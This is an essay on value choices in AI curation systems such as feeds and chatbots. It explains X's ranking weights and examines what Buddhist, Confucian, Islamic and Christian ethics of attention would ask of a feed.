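# Whose Idea of a Healthy Information Diet Should AI Curation Follow?

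## What an AI curator decides when it fills a feed

A curation system is software that selects and orders content for people, such as a social network's feed, a news recommender, or an AI assistant that picks sources and summarises them. The yearly Digital News Report from the Reuters Institute (2026), a research centre at the University of Oxford, drew on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. On average, 54% used social media and video networks for news, compared with 52% for television and 51% for news organisations' websites and apps, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026). The networks had never ranked first before.

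An information diet is everything a person reads, watches and hears over a period. Curation software shapes that diet, and because there is always more material than room on the screen, its selections have to favour some idea of what deserves attention. Users have different ideas about this, so a half hour on an app that is good for a Buddhist monk would be a poor one for a campaigning journalist.

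### Where the diet comparison comes from, and where it fails

In 1983 the psychologist George Miller coined the word "informavore" for an organism that lives on information much as the body lives on food. Miller counted all higher organisms as informavores, but this description doesn't imply anything about what any of them ought to read.

Clay Johnson's book *The Information Diet* (2012) applies dietary advice to information. Johnson had worked on Howard Dean's 2004 presidential campaign, where the staff took in so much good news about Dean that they still expected him to win well after he had lost his chance. In an interview, Michigan Public's *Is It Time For You To Go On An 'Information Diet'?* (2012), Johnson argued that minds crave affirmation as bodies crave salt, fat and sugar, and that media companies supply it. The result is a kind of ignorance that comes from overconsumption, according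 to a passage of the book quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Is Your Information Diet Full of Junk Food?* Johnson's remedy adapts a rule from the food writer Michael Pollan: "Seek. Not too much. Mostly facts." He recommends reading a bill in Congress rather than an article about it.

Information is like food in that appetite is a poor guide to benefit. It is harder, though, to say what makes an information diet "healthy". Nutritionists disagree about fat and sugar, but they broadly agree on the bodily outcomes that would settle the matter. A lack of vitamin C causes scurvy in Catholics and Confucians alike, and both traditions regard scurvy as bad. There is no such agreed outcome for information. The closest is well-being, and *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges that there is little consensus on how to define it. The paper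 is a synthesis by some twenty researchers from universities, broadcasters and companies such as Meta, Google and Spotify, and it remains the best single guide to how values get into these systems.

In Johnson's information diet, the healthy person is a well-informed citizen who checks the legislation. That is a respectable ideal, but it is a civic one rather than a medical finding. The promotional text in Boing Boing's *Excerpt from The Information Diet, by Clay Johnson* (2012) instead promises a balance "that works for you", which lets each reader set the standard. Letting readers do so is also a moral position, and many traditions reject it.

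Reading also differs from eating in that one person's choices have more effect on other people. Johnson described how news sites tested rival headlines for a story and promoted whichever drew the most clicks, so each click helped decide what strangers would see next.

"Healthy" therefore runs together four questions, which need separate answers:

1. How much should a person take in?
2. What content should it be?
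3. In what manner should the person attend to it: calmly or anxiously, actively or passively, by intention or by habit?
4. What effects does it have on other people?

A man who spends four hours a night reading only accurate reporting, in a state of dread, has an information diet that is good in content but bad in amount and manner. The remedies also differ, since a time limit changes how much he reads but not what he reads. Some researchers suspect that how people spend their time online matters more than how much time they spend, with active use helping them and passive use hurting them, though Stray and colleagues describe the evidence on social media and well-being as conflicting.

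### From a pool of posts to a screen

Most large recommenders share a design, and the social network X is unusually open about its own. Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X added its working weights to its published code on 13 August 2026. The most useful guide to that code is *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post by someone outside X who read through it carefully with the help of AI.

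The software first gathers candidates. Moderators and their tools have already removed whatever breaks the platform's rules, and a fast filter then cuts what may be billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand. X draws candidates from accounts the user follows and from a global pool of strangers' posts, so someone who follows only family and parish gets posts from other people too. The rules on what to exclude and the decision to include strangers are both value choices that people have already made.

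Next, a model predicts how the viewer will respond to each candidate post. X's model makes about sixty predictions per post, including how likely the viewer is to like it, reply, copy the link, follow the author, mute or report, and how many seconds the viewer will look at it. Such behaviour is called engagement, which Stray and colleagues define as user behaviours that arise in normal use and that people think correlate with value to someone. The correlation is loose. For instance, if older people read more slowly, time spent on a page will overstate how much they liked it.

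The operator makes a value choice at this stage when it decides which reader responses to predict. If it doesn't predict whether a reader will be glad next week to have seen a post, the ranking can't take that into account. Some operators look beyond behaviour. Facebook has asked users whether individual posts were worth their time, and the Swedish public broadcaster has its editors rate each story for importance and public service value.

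The software then turns the predictions into one number:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is a predicted response, and each w is its ranking weight, which sets how much the response counts. In the version the blog post describes, a like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20, and a report −234.

Two posts by strangers, with invented probabilities, show how weights affect ranking. A like has a weight of 0.5 and a reply has a weight of 5. A photograph of a harbour at dawn has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.10. A post sneering at a politician has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 5 = 0.17 and ranks first. If the reply weight is cut from 5 to 1, the photograph scores 0.06 and the political post 0.05, so the photograph ranks first even though nobody has retrained the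 model or learned anything new about the viewer.

X's weight for a report multiplies the chance that a particular viewer will report the post, and that chance is normally tiny. Many people were therefore wrong to claim, after dividing the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5, that one report cancels 468 likes. X's engineers explain in the code that the weights also make up for how rare an action is. So a weight combines a judgement of the action's worth with a correction for its frequency, and an outsider cannot recover the judgement from the number alone.

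Platforms often adjust these weights, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* noted after an earlier release of the code in 2023. By early December 2026, X had changed the weight for "not interested" from −43.2 to −55.72, according to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's reading of the newest release. Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, and the weight for a like had also risen, to 0.708, so the penalty fell from the equivalent of about 86 likes to about 79.

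After scoring posts, the software reranks them by comparing them with one another and adjusting the order. On X, the second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and the third keeps 43.75%, down to a floor of 25%. A post from an account the user doesn't follow keeps 75%. The software may also raise one post by a little-known author to around fifteenth place, and it holds back posts that resemble each other too closely. These small rules concern fairness to newcomers, priority for accounts the user chose, and variety, and none of them follows from the predictions.

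The last step is display. X selects 50 posts but shows 35, because a separate visibility check removes some after the ranking. That check is stricter for posts from strangers than for posts from followed accounts. The advertising software can then reorder the posts so that advertisements appear beside suitable ones, which means somebody decided that advertisers' preferences may override the ranking.

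### The default and the measure of success

Two further choices lie outside the pipeline and probably matter more than any weight.

One decision is the default, the setting a user gets without choosing anything. On X, the default is the "For You" feed, which opens with the app, according to a TechCrunch report that Slashdot quoted. Stray and colleagues say that building controls people actually use is an open problem in the field, and they cite research in which users didn't notice the effects of working controls, even when those effects were large. Many people therefore get whatever curation policy the default sets.

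The other is the measure of success, the figure a company uses to judge whether a change to the system was an improvement. Stray and colleagues describe a news service that wants more political diversity. Staff write a question for human raters, such as whether a set of articles includes constructive contributions from several perspectives. They train a model on the answers, build it into the ranking and try it on a small group of users. If diversity rises but engagement falls, the staff can't calculate whether the trade was worth it, and in practice they negotiate. If they keep the change, they may limit how far later changes can erode the gain in diversity.

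In 2020, researchers working with Twitter came close to setting the weights from data alone. They took the rarely used "see less often" button as the true sign of a bad recommendation, and from it they inferred the value of likes, shares and every other action. But the method needed a starting point, and people picked the button. Stray and colleagues make the general point that "there is no entirely bottom-up or value-neutral method of ethics."

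Designers make most of these choices, mostly in response to problems. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) found that companies fix problems one at a time, beginning with those their own staff can see, which privileges the staff's moral views. The 2022 synthesis has a milder version of the same problem. It drew its list of values from earlier compilations, including some African and feminist sources, then refined the list with about forty members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit body of companies, universities and civil society groups. Tradition and history are on the list, but they did not come up as particularly relevant to online platforms. The synthesis notes that the importance of such values varies considerably between cultures. Forty people from a mosque network or a clan association might well have ordered the values differently.

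### When an assistant answers instead

A feed arranges whole items that other people wrote, without waiting for a question. An AI assistant usually starts with a question, then finds sources and writes a single answer from them. So its value choices lie in which sources it consults, what it leaves out, how it words a contested matter and whether it refers the reader elsewhere. A reader can at least scroll down to the next post in a feed, but doesn't see what a summary omits.

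Only a minority of people deliberately get news from AI chatbots so far. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts weekly use at 10% across its markets, up from 7% a year earlier, with 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Only 1% call chatbots their main source. Among these weekly users, 42% ask follow-up questions, 34% ask for summaries, and 33% ask the chatbot to assess how reliable a news source is. People don't ask a feed for that kind of assessment, and those who ask a chatbot for it are handing over the judgement about content itself.

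Publishers worry that people will read a chatbot's answer and not visit the source. In 27 markets, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% from search engines. The gap mostly reflects how few people use chatbots for news. Only 9% of respondents in those markets did so, which means a little under half of chatbot news users said they regularly click through. That share is self-reported and may be too high.

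Many more people encounter AI summaries without seeking them out. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that in a separate survey, 57% had seen or used AI-generated answers in a search engine during the previous week, and 38% had used generative AI to get information, up from 11% in 2024. Convenience was the main attraction: 64% chose faster and easier answers as a reason, and only 21% chose more reliable ones. The survey covered Argentina, Australia, Japan, the United States and five European countries (Reuters Institute, *Generative AI and News Report 2026*, 2026). It included no countries in Africa or South Asia, although Africa is among the regions where chatbot use for news has grown most.

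### Disagreement, relativism and pluralism

People disagree about what deserves attention, but that alone doesn't settle who is right, just as disagreement about the cause of cholera didn't settle what caused it. In explaining why recommenders have no single definition of value, Stray and colleagues (2021) touch on three different ideas that often appear together: philosophy, political pluralism and context.

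Relativism is the view that what is right depends on the standards of a culture or a person. For a relativist about cultures, a feed in Jakarta is good if it fits Jakarta's standards, and there is no other basis for criticizing it. This offers little to a minority in Jakarta unless someone counts them as a separate culture. Relativism also doesn't require tolerance, though it sounds tolerant, because a culture whose standards call for imposing them on others is right, by those standards, to do so.

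Value pluralism is the view, associated above all with the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, that there are several real goods, which can conflict and cannot all be reduced to one. Calm and alertness to injustice are both goods, and an hour spent on one may reduce the other. A pluralist can accept many balances between the two as reasonable and still call a feed bad if it serves neither.

The difference affects how a curator should be designed. A relativist about cultures has reason to survey each country and set the weights to match the results. A pluralist has reason to allow a range of settings and rule some out, whatever a survey finds. Someone who has noticed only that people disagree doesn't yet have a reason to choose any particular design.

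### The decision

Whoever sets the policy of a worldwide curation system has to say what counts as healthy by default in four respects: the amount of information, its content, how people attend to it, and its effects on others. They also have to say whether these defaults vary by country, community or person, who may change them, and what result would show that one was a mistake. Anyone judging a system already in use can ask the people who run it the same questions.

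Leaving the choice to users does not settle the question. Stray and colleagues raise the case of a person whose behaviour suggests an eating disorder and who asks for dieting videos. If research indicates that such videos harm people with the condition, may the system withhold them, or must it? The next time the person opens the app, the system will either withhold the videos, which is paternalism (steering a person's choice for that person's own good), or supply them, which treats a stated wish as decisive.

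## What Buddhist and Confucian ethics ask of attention

The comparison between information and food is much older than the word "informavore". In the *Puttamansa Sutta* (Access to Insight), an early discourse, the Buddha names edible food, sense-impression, volitional thought and consciousness as the four "nutriments" that sustain living beings. On this view, what people see and hear nourishes them, as food does. Confucius taught in China in roughly the same period. When a student asked him how to be good to other people, he told the student what not to look at.

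Buddhist and Confucian ethics both treat attention as something a person trains over years. When a curation system predicts what people will respond to, its predictions are based on their attention as it is now, in the untrained state that this training is meant to change.

### Sense impressions as food

Buddhism is a family of traditions that began about 2,600 years ago. In *A Buddhist Perspective on AI*, Hershock (2025) names three commitments they share: to end the suffering of all sentient beings, to see all things as interdependent and without a fixed nature, and to hold that people's experience follows from their values and intentions (their karma) rather than from fate or chance.

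The discourse on the nutriments illustrates each kind of food with an image. The image for edible food is a couple who run out of provisions while crossing a desert with their only son and survive by eating his flesh. Nobody would eat that meal for pleasure, and the Buddha asks his monks to see all food the same way. In Plum Village's *Discourse on the Four Kinds of Nutriments*, the image for sense impressions is a cow that has lost its skin. Wherever it goes, insects and maggots from the earth, the dust and the plants fasten on it and suck its blood.

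The cow suffers because it is exposed, and insects would bite it in a pleasant field too. Read strictly, the image counts against a photograph of a harbour at dawn as well as a sneering post. The Buddha was speaking to monks who sought release from the cycle of rebirth, and Nyanaponika Thera, in *The Four Nutriments of Life*, describes the teaching as leading to the root of all existence and to its uprooting. The teaching gives a designer a reason to show fewer posts but no way to rank them.

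Thich Nhat Hanh, the Vietnamese monk who founded the Plum Village community in France, adapted the teaching for modern lay life. He recast the last of the five traditional lay precepts, which is to avoid intoxicants, as a training in mindful consumption. The training covers all four nutriments, and it lists alcohol, websites, electronic games, films, magazines and conversations among the things that can carry toxins. If only some websites are toxic, a person can choose among them, and a feed can help or hinder that choice. But the person who takes on the training judges what is toxic by looking closely at what each thing does to body and mind. A company that removed "toxic" posts for everyone would not be following this practice, even if it removed the posts people would have rejected themselves.

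### Attention as a skill with a purpose

In the Buddhist texts, mindfulness is one of eight parts of a path, and the part just before it, right effort, consists almost entirely of judging. The practitioner tries to prevent unwholesome states of mind, weaken those already present, bring about wholesome ones and maintain them. On this view, someone who feels envious after looking at other people's holiday photographs should notice the envy, recognise it as unwholesome and stop encouraging it. Popular Western accounts, by contrast, describe mindfulness as attention to the present moment without judgement.

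More than fifty scholars criticize the technology industry in *From an attention economy to an ecology of attending. A manifesto* (Bombaerts, Hannes and colleagues, 2024). The manifesto begins with Thomas Davenport and John Beck's 2001 business book *The Attention Economy*, which treats attention as a currency for companies to win. It then takes a European Parliament resolution of December 2023 on addictive design as typical of the liberal reply, which holds that attention belongs to the user and that the law should protect it from capture. The two sides disagree about who owns attention, but both treat it as a resource.

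Bombaerts and colleagues reply in their manifesto that attention is never neutral, so no one can simply hand it back. What people notice depends on their worldview and moral habits, which depend in turn on what they have been attending to. If a man's feed has trained him for five years to look for insults, giving him full control of its settings returns the choice to someone the feed has partly formed. Bombaerts and colleagues therefore ask what attention is for. Drawing on the Buddhist resolve to relieve suffering, they answer that people should attend to suffering in order to do something about it.

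The description of liberalism is thin. It rests on one document, as the signatories admit, and that document goes well beyond advice about self-control, since it also called for attention-seeking features to be off by design. A liberal could also accept that feeds shape their users and still think each user is the right person to decide. The argument does show that a user's satisfaction is weak evidence that a feed is good, since the feed may have helped produce the wants it satisfies.

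Recent writers recognise a right to direct one's attention as one wills and a right to be free from distraction. In *The Attention Economy and the Right to Attention*, Fortney (2025) draws on texts of the Theravāda and Mahāyāna, the two main branches of Buddhism, to derive a third right, which is to strengthen our ordinarily weak capacity to control attention. An app with no notifications or advertisements may respect the freedom from distraction, but a person of average self-control may still open it for a minute and stay for an hour. Under Fortney's right, the designer should ask whether that person will be better able to stop next month.

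On a modest reading, the right would require a company not to weaken the capacity, so the company might remove autoplay. On a more demanding reading, the company would have to help people practise, which would make it something like a teacher. Either way, a right raises fewer worries about paternalism than a duty would, because its holder can decline to use it.

Hershock argues that freedom of intention depends on freedom of attention. People can change their values and habits, but they begin by making an effort to direct their own attention. If software keeps capturing that attention, they lose the means of revising what they want, and "the line between choice and compulsion dissolves."

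In an earlier article, *The Intelligence Revolution and the New Great Game*, Hershock (2020) explains why giving people what they want may make matters worse. To get better at getting what they want, people have to get better at wanting, which means continuing to feel that something is missing. On this account, a feed would leave its users less content as it got better at predicting their likes. Hershock supports this empirical claim with Buddhist psychology but no measurements, so a designer should test it before building it into a ranking.

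His positive proposals are easier to apply. He wants technology to support intelligent human practices rather than replace them with smart services, foster concentration, promote freedom of attention and intention, and help people become better at appreciating and helping one another. An AI assistant that condenses every argument into three lines does badly on the first of these, even if its summaries are accurate. In its data principles, the Nan Tien Institute, a Buddhist-founded college in Australia, similarly presents screen-time limits as training in attention and intention, to go with meditation and reflection. It rejects the idea that they are a "well-being" extra, and a timer that locks the phone after an hour would not provide the training it has in mind.

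Hershock holds that no existing ethical framework, Buddhism included, is sufficient to guide the whole world's feeds. He compares a good arrangement to an ecosystem, where different species contribute to one another's lives, rather than a zoo, where they merely live side by side. By that standard, a company that offered a menu of Buddhist, Confucian and secular feeds would fall short, because the feeds would coexist without contributing to one another.

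### Looking as part of conduct

The Confucian tradition grew from the teachings of Confucius (551–479 BCE), which his followers collected in the *Analects*. Its central virtue is *ren*, or humaneness, which means caring for others as for oneself and helping them flourish. People learn it first in the family and then from teachers, friends and moral examples. They express it through *li*, or ritual, which includes both ceremonies and everyday ways of showing respect.

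In *Analects* 12.1 the student Yan Hui asks about *ren*, and Confucius tells him to restrain himself and return to ritual. When Yan Hui asks for details, Confucius tells him not to look at, listen to, say or do anything contrary to ritual. The same rule therefore covers looking, speech and action. On a natural modern reading, someone who watches a clip of a stranger's humiliation has behaved badly towards that stranger, even if the clip leaves the viewer calm and has none of the effects on the mind that a Buddhist account would count as harm.

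In this passage, Confucius asks Yan Hui, a gifted student, to control what he himself looks at, and also tells him that becoming humane depends on oneself and not on others. A Confucian who wanted to use the passage to justify controlling what other people look at, as a censor might, would need a further argument.

Zhu Xi (1130–1200), whose reading of the classics shaped later Confucianism, gave attention a larger role. *Confucian Philosophy for the Digital Good Life* (Sta. Maria, 2025), a doctoral dissertation at Delft University of Technology, explains his idea of *jing*, or reverential attention, as concentrating on a person, task or idea with a respect that pushes selfish motives aside. Zhu Xi compared it to having two eyes and said that when they are open and see, that is already right action. He worried that meditation had made some of his contemporaries self-absorbed, so he tied sitting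 quietly to the study of books, relationships and daily affairs, and that study to the duty to improve one's family and society.

He applied the same discipline to reading. Students were to go over a text many times, recite it aloud and discuss its difficulties with others, because they could see the moral principles in it only by reading carefully. Sta. Maria adds that the patience this builds can help people pursue long-term moral goals. A feed of fifty short items trains people to read quickly and move on, even if every item is true and kind.

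Modern Confucian writers add that individuals can't do this alone. Dennis and Ziliotti (2023), in *Living Well Together Online*, argue that individual theories of digital wellbeing help explain self-regulation but are incomplete, because social media also connect people. Liang (2026), in *Resisting Technology Addiction with Mencius*, draws on the early Confucian Mencius's principle "don't forget, don't force". Mencius told of a farmer who killed his seedlings by tugging at them to help them grow. Liang argues that willpower is not enough to resist products that specialists have designed to be addictive, and that coercion is no better. He cites a 2017 Caixin report on a digital detox camp where staff beat teenagers and locked them in a dark room. He proposes instead that whole families, adults included, create healthy habits together, and that society do the same on a larger scale.

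### From the self to the world

The *Great Learning*, a short Confucian classic, describes moral influence as spreading outwards. People cultivate themselves, then bring order to their households, then to their states, and finally bring peace to the world. Sta. Maria adapts this into four spheres and takes one problem from each: mindfulness apps for the self, abuse in online games for personal relationships, polarisation for politics, and AI's disruption of concepts such as "friend" for the world. A designer who considers only the user's wellbeing addresses the first sphere and leaves out the other three.

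In their chapter on mindfulness apps, Sta. Maria and Matthew Dennis acknowledge that studies have found reductions in stress, anxiety and depression, though the results aren't conclusive. They object to what the apps leave out. Stop, Breathe & Think, for example, asks users how they feel before and after a session but does not encourage them to ask why. The apps teach a warehouse worker exhausted by an unsafe shift that the problem is her reaction and that she alone can fix it. In 2021 Amazon, then under criticism for its working conditions, put a small booth for mindfulness exercises in the middle of a warehouse. Critics call this use of meditation "McMindfulness".

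Sta. Maria and Dennis design an alternative, Confucian course in which users sit quietly, attend to an idea such as humaneness, and then consider whose life around them is going badly and what might improve it. They can do this in groups. The app may also deliberately interrupt their calm with news about their own area from outlets of different political leanings, perhaps three times a day or only when something serious has happened. If a user writes about unjust conditions at work, it may recommend authors who campaigned for workers' rights.

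Sta. Maria and his co-author Sabine Roeser start their discussion of polarisation from research that traces much online hostility, and often differences of opinion too, to attachment to one's own group and dislike of the other. Showing people the other side's posts may then give them more to dislike. Mencius offers another approach. He reminded a king who was neglecting his subjects that the king had once spared an ox on its way to sacrifice because it looked like an innocent man going to execution. Mencius had him recall the compassion he had felt, then asked why it reached an animal and not his own people.

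The chapter turns this into a prompt. Before users see posts from political opponents, the screen pauses for a few seconds and a prompt asks them to recall caring for someone close to them and to extend that feeling to their opponents. The nearest evidence comes from a Twitter experiment in which Saveski and colleagues (2022) showed people tweets from the other side of politics. Those who first read a reminder to think of a disagreement with a friend were more likely to understand why the other side held its views. That reminder was a single sentence, with no pause or imaginative exercise, so the result supports the Confucian version only indirectly. The pause might also annoy users and provoke the hostility it is meant to prevent. Sta. Maria and Roeser would let users cancel it and would show it only occasionally.

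The chapter also suggests topic labels based on needs that everyone shares. A post for or against welfare might carry the label "freedom from consistent anxiety". Users who reply civilly to provocative posts could earn a "responsible commenter" badge, and the most respectful comment could appear first. The badge draws on the Confucian idea of the imperfect example, a person worth imitating in one respect but ordinary in others. Nobody has tested these designs, and the chapter tentatively lets an AI system decide which comments count as respectful.

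### Objections and replies

The charge that mindfulness merely helps people cope applies to both traditions once a company sells them. Bombaerts and colleagues reply that Buddhist attention belongs with ethics and wisdom, and loses its purpose without them. This answers the charge against Buddhism, but a company can quote the whole eightfold path in its app and still treat stress as the user's own fault. Sta. Maria and Dennis also face the objection that any personal app makes people more dependent and more individualistic. They reply that the app should be a temporary scaffold that keeps reminding users to practise without it and to meet in person, and that it might even stop working after a set time. They concede that they don't know how to persuade a company to build a product that urges its customers to leave. This would be harder still for a feed, because a firm that judges changes by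 engagement would count users leaving as a failure even when that was the aim.

Rulers can call any complaint a threat to Confucian harmony, but the Confucian texts give such rulers little support. In the *Analects*, the noble person harmonises with others without being the same as them, while the petty person is the same as others but doesn't harmonise with them. Mencius rebuked kings to their faces, and Sta. Maria describes harmony as relations in which people help to fulfil one another without forced uniformity. Chinese state rules on feeds are a separate matter and shouldn't be mistaken for Confucian ethics.

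A ranking could still suppress dissent without a ruler's involvement. Suppose a worker writes furiously about unpaid wages and a manager replies calmly. A model that promotes the most respectful comment will probably promote the manager's, because courtesy is easier to detect than justice. Sta. Maria and Roeser deliberately require little more than refraining from abuse, so that people from many traditions can accept their standard. A designer who wants to leave room for protest should rank abusive comments lower without penalizing anger.

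Buddhists disagree among themselves, as do Confucians, so a company that offers a "Buddhist" or "Confucian" setting is choosing between views that lead to different products. A Buddhist who follows the image of the skinless cow has reason to cut down on all input, while one who follows the manifesto has reason to seek out news of suffering if it leads to action. Among Confucians, Mencius held that people are born with "sprouts" of compassion, shame, respect and moral judgement, which is why the proposed prompts try to draw out feelings that users already have. Xunzi, writing in the third century BCE, thought that human nature was bad and had no such sprouts. His followers would expect little from a prompt and more from firm rules and good teachers.

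### What each would have a feed do

A feed built on the Buddhist accounts would show fewer items and come to an end. It would include reports of suffering, with some indication of the causes and what a reader could do, so a stream of soothing images would not be enough. It would add a short delay between impulse and action, such as before the next video starts or an angry post goes out, and let the user decide. It would leave out features that rely on craving, such as endless scrolling and notifications timed to bring people back. A designer who rewards predicted viewing time without checking whether people meant to stay violates these requirements. One practical test is to ask users how long they intend to spend when they open the app, and check whether they get better at keeping to it over several months.

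A Confucian feed would start with people the user has obligations to, such as relatives, friends, colleagues and neighbours, and then widen to the city, the country and the world. X's practice of ranking posts lower when they come from accounts the user doesn't follow is slightly similar, although following an account is hardly a relationship. The feed would show people worth imitating, without hiding their flaws, and a few long texts worth rereading. It would slow down exchanges between opponents, and might ask a user to read a whole article before replying to its author. It would remove clips that present a private person's disgrace as entertainment, even if many people wanted to watch them. It would keep criticism of an official's conduct in office, since Mencius criticized kings for how they ruled.

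## What Islamic, Christian and Ubuntu ethics ask of attention

A Confucian feed would drop the clip of a stranger's humiliation because watching it wrongs the stranger. Muslims have a further reason to look away, because they are accountable for what they take in as well as what they say. In Qur'an 17:36, God warns people not to pursue what they have no knowledge of, because they will have to answer for their hearing, sight and heart.

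In Islamic, Christian and Ubuntu ethics, people owe attention to someone besides themselves: God, a neighbour in trouble, or the community that raised them. A feed that leaves its users calm, informed and satisfied still fails by these standards if those users have neglected someone they owe attention to.

### Verifying, keeping quiet and looking away

Qur'an 49:6 requires believers to verify (*tabayyun*) news that an evildoer brings, so that they don't harm people in ignorance and regret it. *Tabayyun Digital* (Meerangani, Mohd Nor and colleagues, 2025) recounts the incident behind the verse. Muhammad had sent a companion, al-Walid ibn 'Uqba, to collect the alms tax from a clan. Al-Walid misunderstood what he saw, became frightened and returned with an inaccurate report, which Muhammad almost acted on.

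The verse is meant to prevent harm, so a claim needs more checking when a mistake could do more damage. *Tabayyun and Qurʾānic Digital Ethics against Misinformation and Hate Speech in Pakistan* also treats verification as most urgent where harm to others is most likely. For example, a rumour that a named shopkeeper sells spoiled meat needs more checking than a rumour about next year's phones.

Passing on a report can be wrong even when the report is true. In *The Concept of Verification (Tabayyun) in Receiving and Conveying News*, the Federal Territories Mufti's Office tells of a man who spoke ill of a friend to the caliph Umar ibn Abd al-Aziz. Umar proposed to investigate, saying that the man was the evildoer described in Quran 49:6 if he was lying and the malicious gossip described in another verse if he was telling the truth, and the man asked for forgiveness.

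In Qur'an 49:12, God forbids suspicion, spying and backbiting, and compares backbiting to eating the flesh of one's dead brother. Muhammad defined backbiting as saying something about a person that he would dislike, even if it is true, so a post can pass a fact-check and still be backbiting. The Mufti's Office, a Malaysian religious authority, also cites a saying that someone who invents kind words to reconcile two people is not a liar. Verification therefore serves people's safety and their relations with one another, and a curation system that ranked purely by accuracy would miss much of the duty.

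The ban on backbiting has exceptions. The thirteenth-century jurist al-Nawawi listed six, including complaining of an injustice to someone who can put it right and warning others of a danger. Reporting on a corrupt minister plausibly falls under both.

In the Qur'an (*An-Nur* 24:30), God has the Prophet tell believing men to lower their gaze and guard their chastity, and the next verse gives women the same instruction. Because the command applies to the person looking, it gives a company good reason not to push sexual images at people who never asked for them, but much weaker reason to hide women's posts. In one saying, Muhammad distinguished an accidental first glance, which God forgives, from a second. Software that rewards viewing time may respond to an accidental pause over a picture by showing more like it. A designer who took the distinction seriously would stop counting viewing time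 for such images.

### Turning a verse into a filter

Meerangani and colleagues propose a three-phase filter called Digital Tabayyun. Suppose a user is about to forward a video accusing a shopkeeper of selling spoiled meat.

1. **Source.** The software checks whether the video is relevant, credible, complete, clear, traceable to its origin and open to verification. It might find a longer version in which the shopkeeper throws the meat away. These tests come from a model in an accounting textbook.
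2. **Action.** The software asks the user to pause before sharing, offers other accounts of the event, flags manipulative wording and suggests further sources.
3. **Impact.** The software weighs public benefit against public harm. Preventing harm comes before gaining a benefit. Between two benefits, the clearer, more certain and more general one takes priority, and between two harms, the lighter one is preferable.

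The software advises the user, who makes the final decision. The proposal is conceptual, and its authors have neither built nor tested it. *The Role of Islamic Values in Addressing Hoaxes and Misinformation*, a literature review, found that social media platforms make little use of *tabayyun*.

The impact phase looks like the weakest part. Meerangani and colleagues suggest estimating harm from keywords, emotional tone and past interactions, which could penalise justified anger, just as ranking comments by courtesy could. The source phase has a similar problem because it scores credibility partly by reputation, which a villager with a phone lacks. The Mufti's Office goes further and tells Muslims to check news with those who have the authority to give it, which is poor advice when the government is the evildoer bringing the news.

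Zubair and Raquib (2020), in *Islamic Perspective on Social Media Technology, Addiction, and Human Values*, start from the purpose of a platform. They use a traditional account in which Islamic law protects religion, life, intellect, wealth and offspring. Jurists rank what serves these objectives as necessities, needs or improvements, and necessities take priority when these conflict. Zubair and Raquib class consciousness of God as a necessity for the intellect, and access to information and free expression as improvements to it. By this ranking, endless scrolling should be removed if it gives people more to read but makes them less able to contemplate. They doubt that screen-time apps can restore values that platforms have already changed, and they cite the medieval theologian al-Ghazali's image of a pilgrim who spends all his time looking after his camel and forgets the journey.

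A Muslim could challenge this ordering from within Islamic law. Verifying reports is a duty that requires access to information. According to a well-known legal maxim, whatever a duty depends on is itself a duty, so access to information must sometimes rank higher than an improvement.

Lokman, Mohd Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Applying Al-Ta'lil bi Al-Hikmah to Social Media Use*, argue that the five objectives are too general to tell anyone whether to share a particular joke, so they look for the wisdom behind each rule. The ban on ridicule protects dignity, so satire that criticizes constructively may be acceptable, while a video that shows contempt for a spouse to get laughs is not. The rule of truthfulness protects public trust, so a partly true claim about a vaccine can be wrong to share if it causes needless fear. This guidance is useful to a person deciding what to post, but a company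 that enforced it would have to decide for millions of people which fears are needless.

### How much of the technology to accept

The Mufti's Office considers communication technology permissible unless its purpose conflicts with Islamic law. Lokman and colleagues also accept the technology, but they regard time as a trust from God, so they object to aimless scrolling even when every item is harmless.

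*Taking Account of Tech*, a paper from the American Muslim research institute Yaqeen, is more doubtful. It describes four positions on modern technology, ranging from the view that it does only harm to the view that it does only good. The author takes the second most critical position, that technology does both but the harm currently outweighs the good. This is an ethical judgement rather than a legal ruling, and the author hopes readers will "fall out of love" with their phones without necessarily throwing them away.

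The author argues that an endless scroll misrepresents what its items are worth by showing footage of a police killing, a shopping advertisement and a joke about parenting in the same format. The user clicks an angry face for one and a laughing face for the next, yet the Qur'an likens the unjust killing of one person to the killing of all mankind. Changing the ranking weights would not help much, because the killing would still be one item in the same stream as the joke. A designer would have to move news of deaths out of the stream to a place where people could stop and respond.

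A feed built on these Islamic accounts would hold back accusations against named people until someone had checked them, and would withhold even true reports of private faults. It would not recommend sexual images, and it would have a stopping point and ask users what they came for. Muslim journalists would object if it treated official sources as the test of truth. Sunni and Shia users would disagree about which scholars are credible, and readers who share the Yaqeen author's view might prefer no feed at all.

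### The appetite for knowledge

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century Catholic theologian, came close to the idea of an information diet. In the *Summa Theologiae* he treats the desire to know as an appetite and places the virtue that governs it, studiousness, under temperance, which also governs eating and drinking. Studiousness restrains the wish to know things for bad reasons and overcomes the body's reluctance to do the work of learning. A feed tempts people to seek knowledge for bad reasons and to avoid that work, since it offers endless things to know and requires almost no effort.

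The opposing vice is curiosity. Aquinas thought that knowing the truth is good in itself, so the fault lies in how a person pursues it. People are guilty of curiosity when they neglect a duty to study something less useful, like priests who read comedies instead of the Gospels. They are also guilty when they learn from a forbidden source such as a demon, study created things without relating them to God, or attempt questions beyond their ability. Aquinas applied similar reasoning to watching other people, which he considered praiseworthy if it inspires the watcher to do better or helps the person watched, and a vice if the aim is to despise them.

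On this account, the same article can be good for one reader and bad for another. A nurse may read about a drug shortage at midnight to prepare for her shift, while her neighbour reads the same article to put off his tax return. The software records the same click from both. It could do better by asking people what they need to learn and holding back other material until they have finished. It could not detect whether they relate their knowledge to God, and a worldwide company would have no good reason to try.

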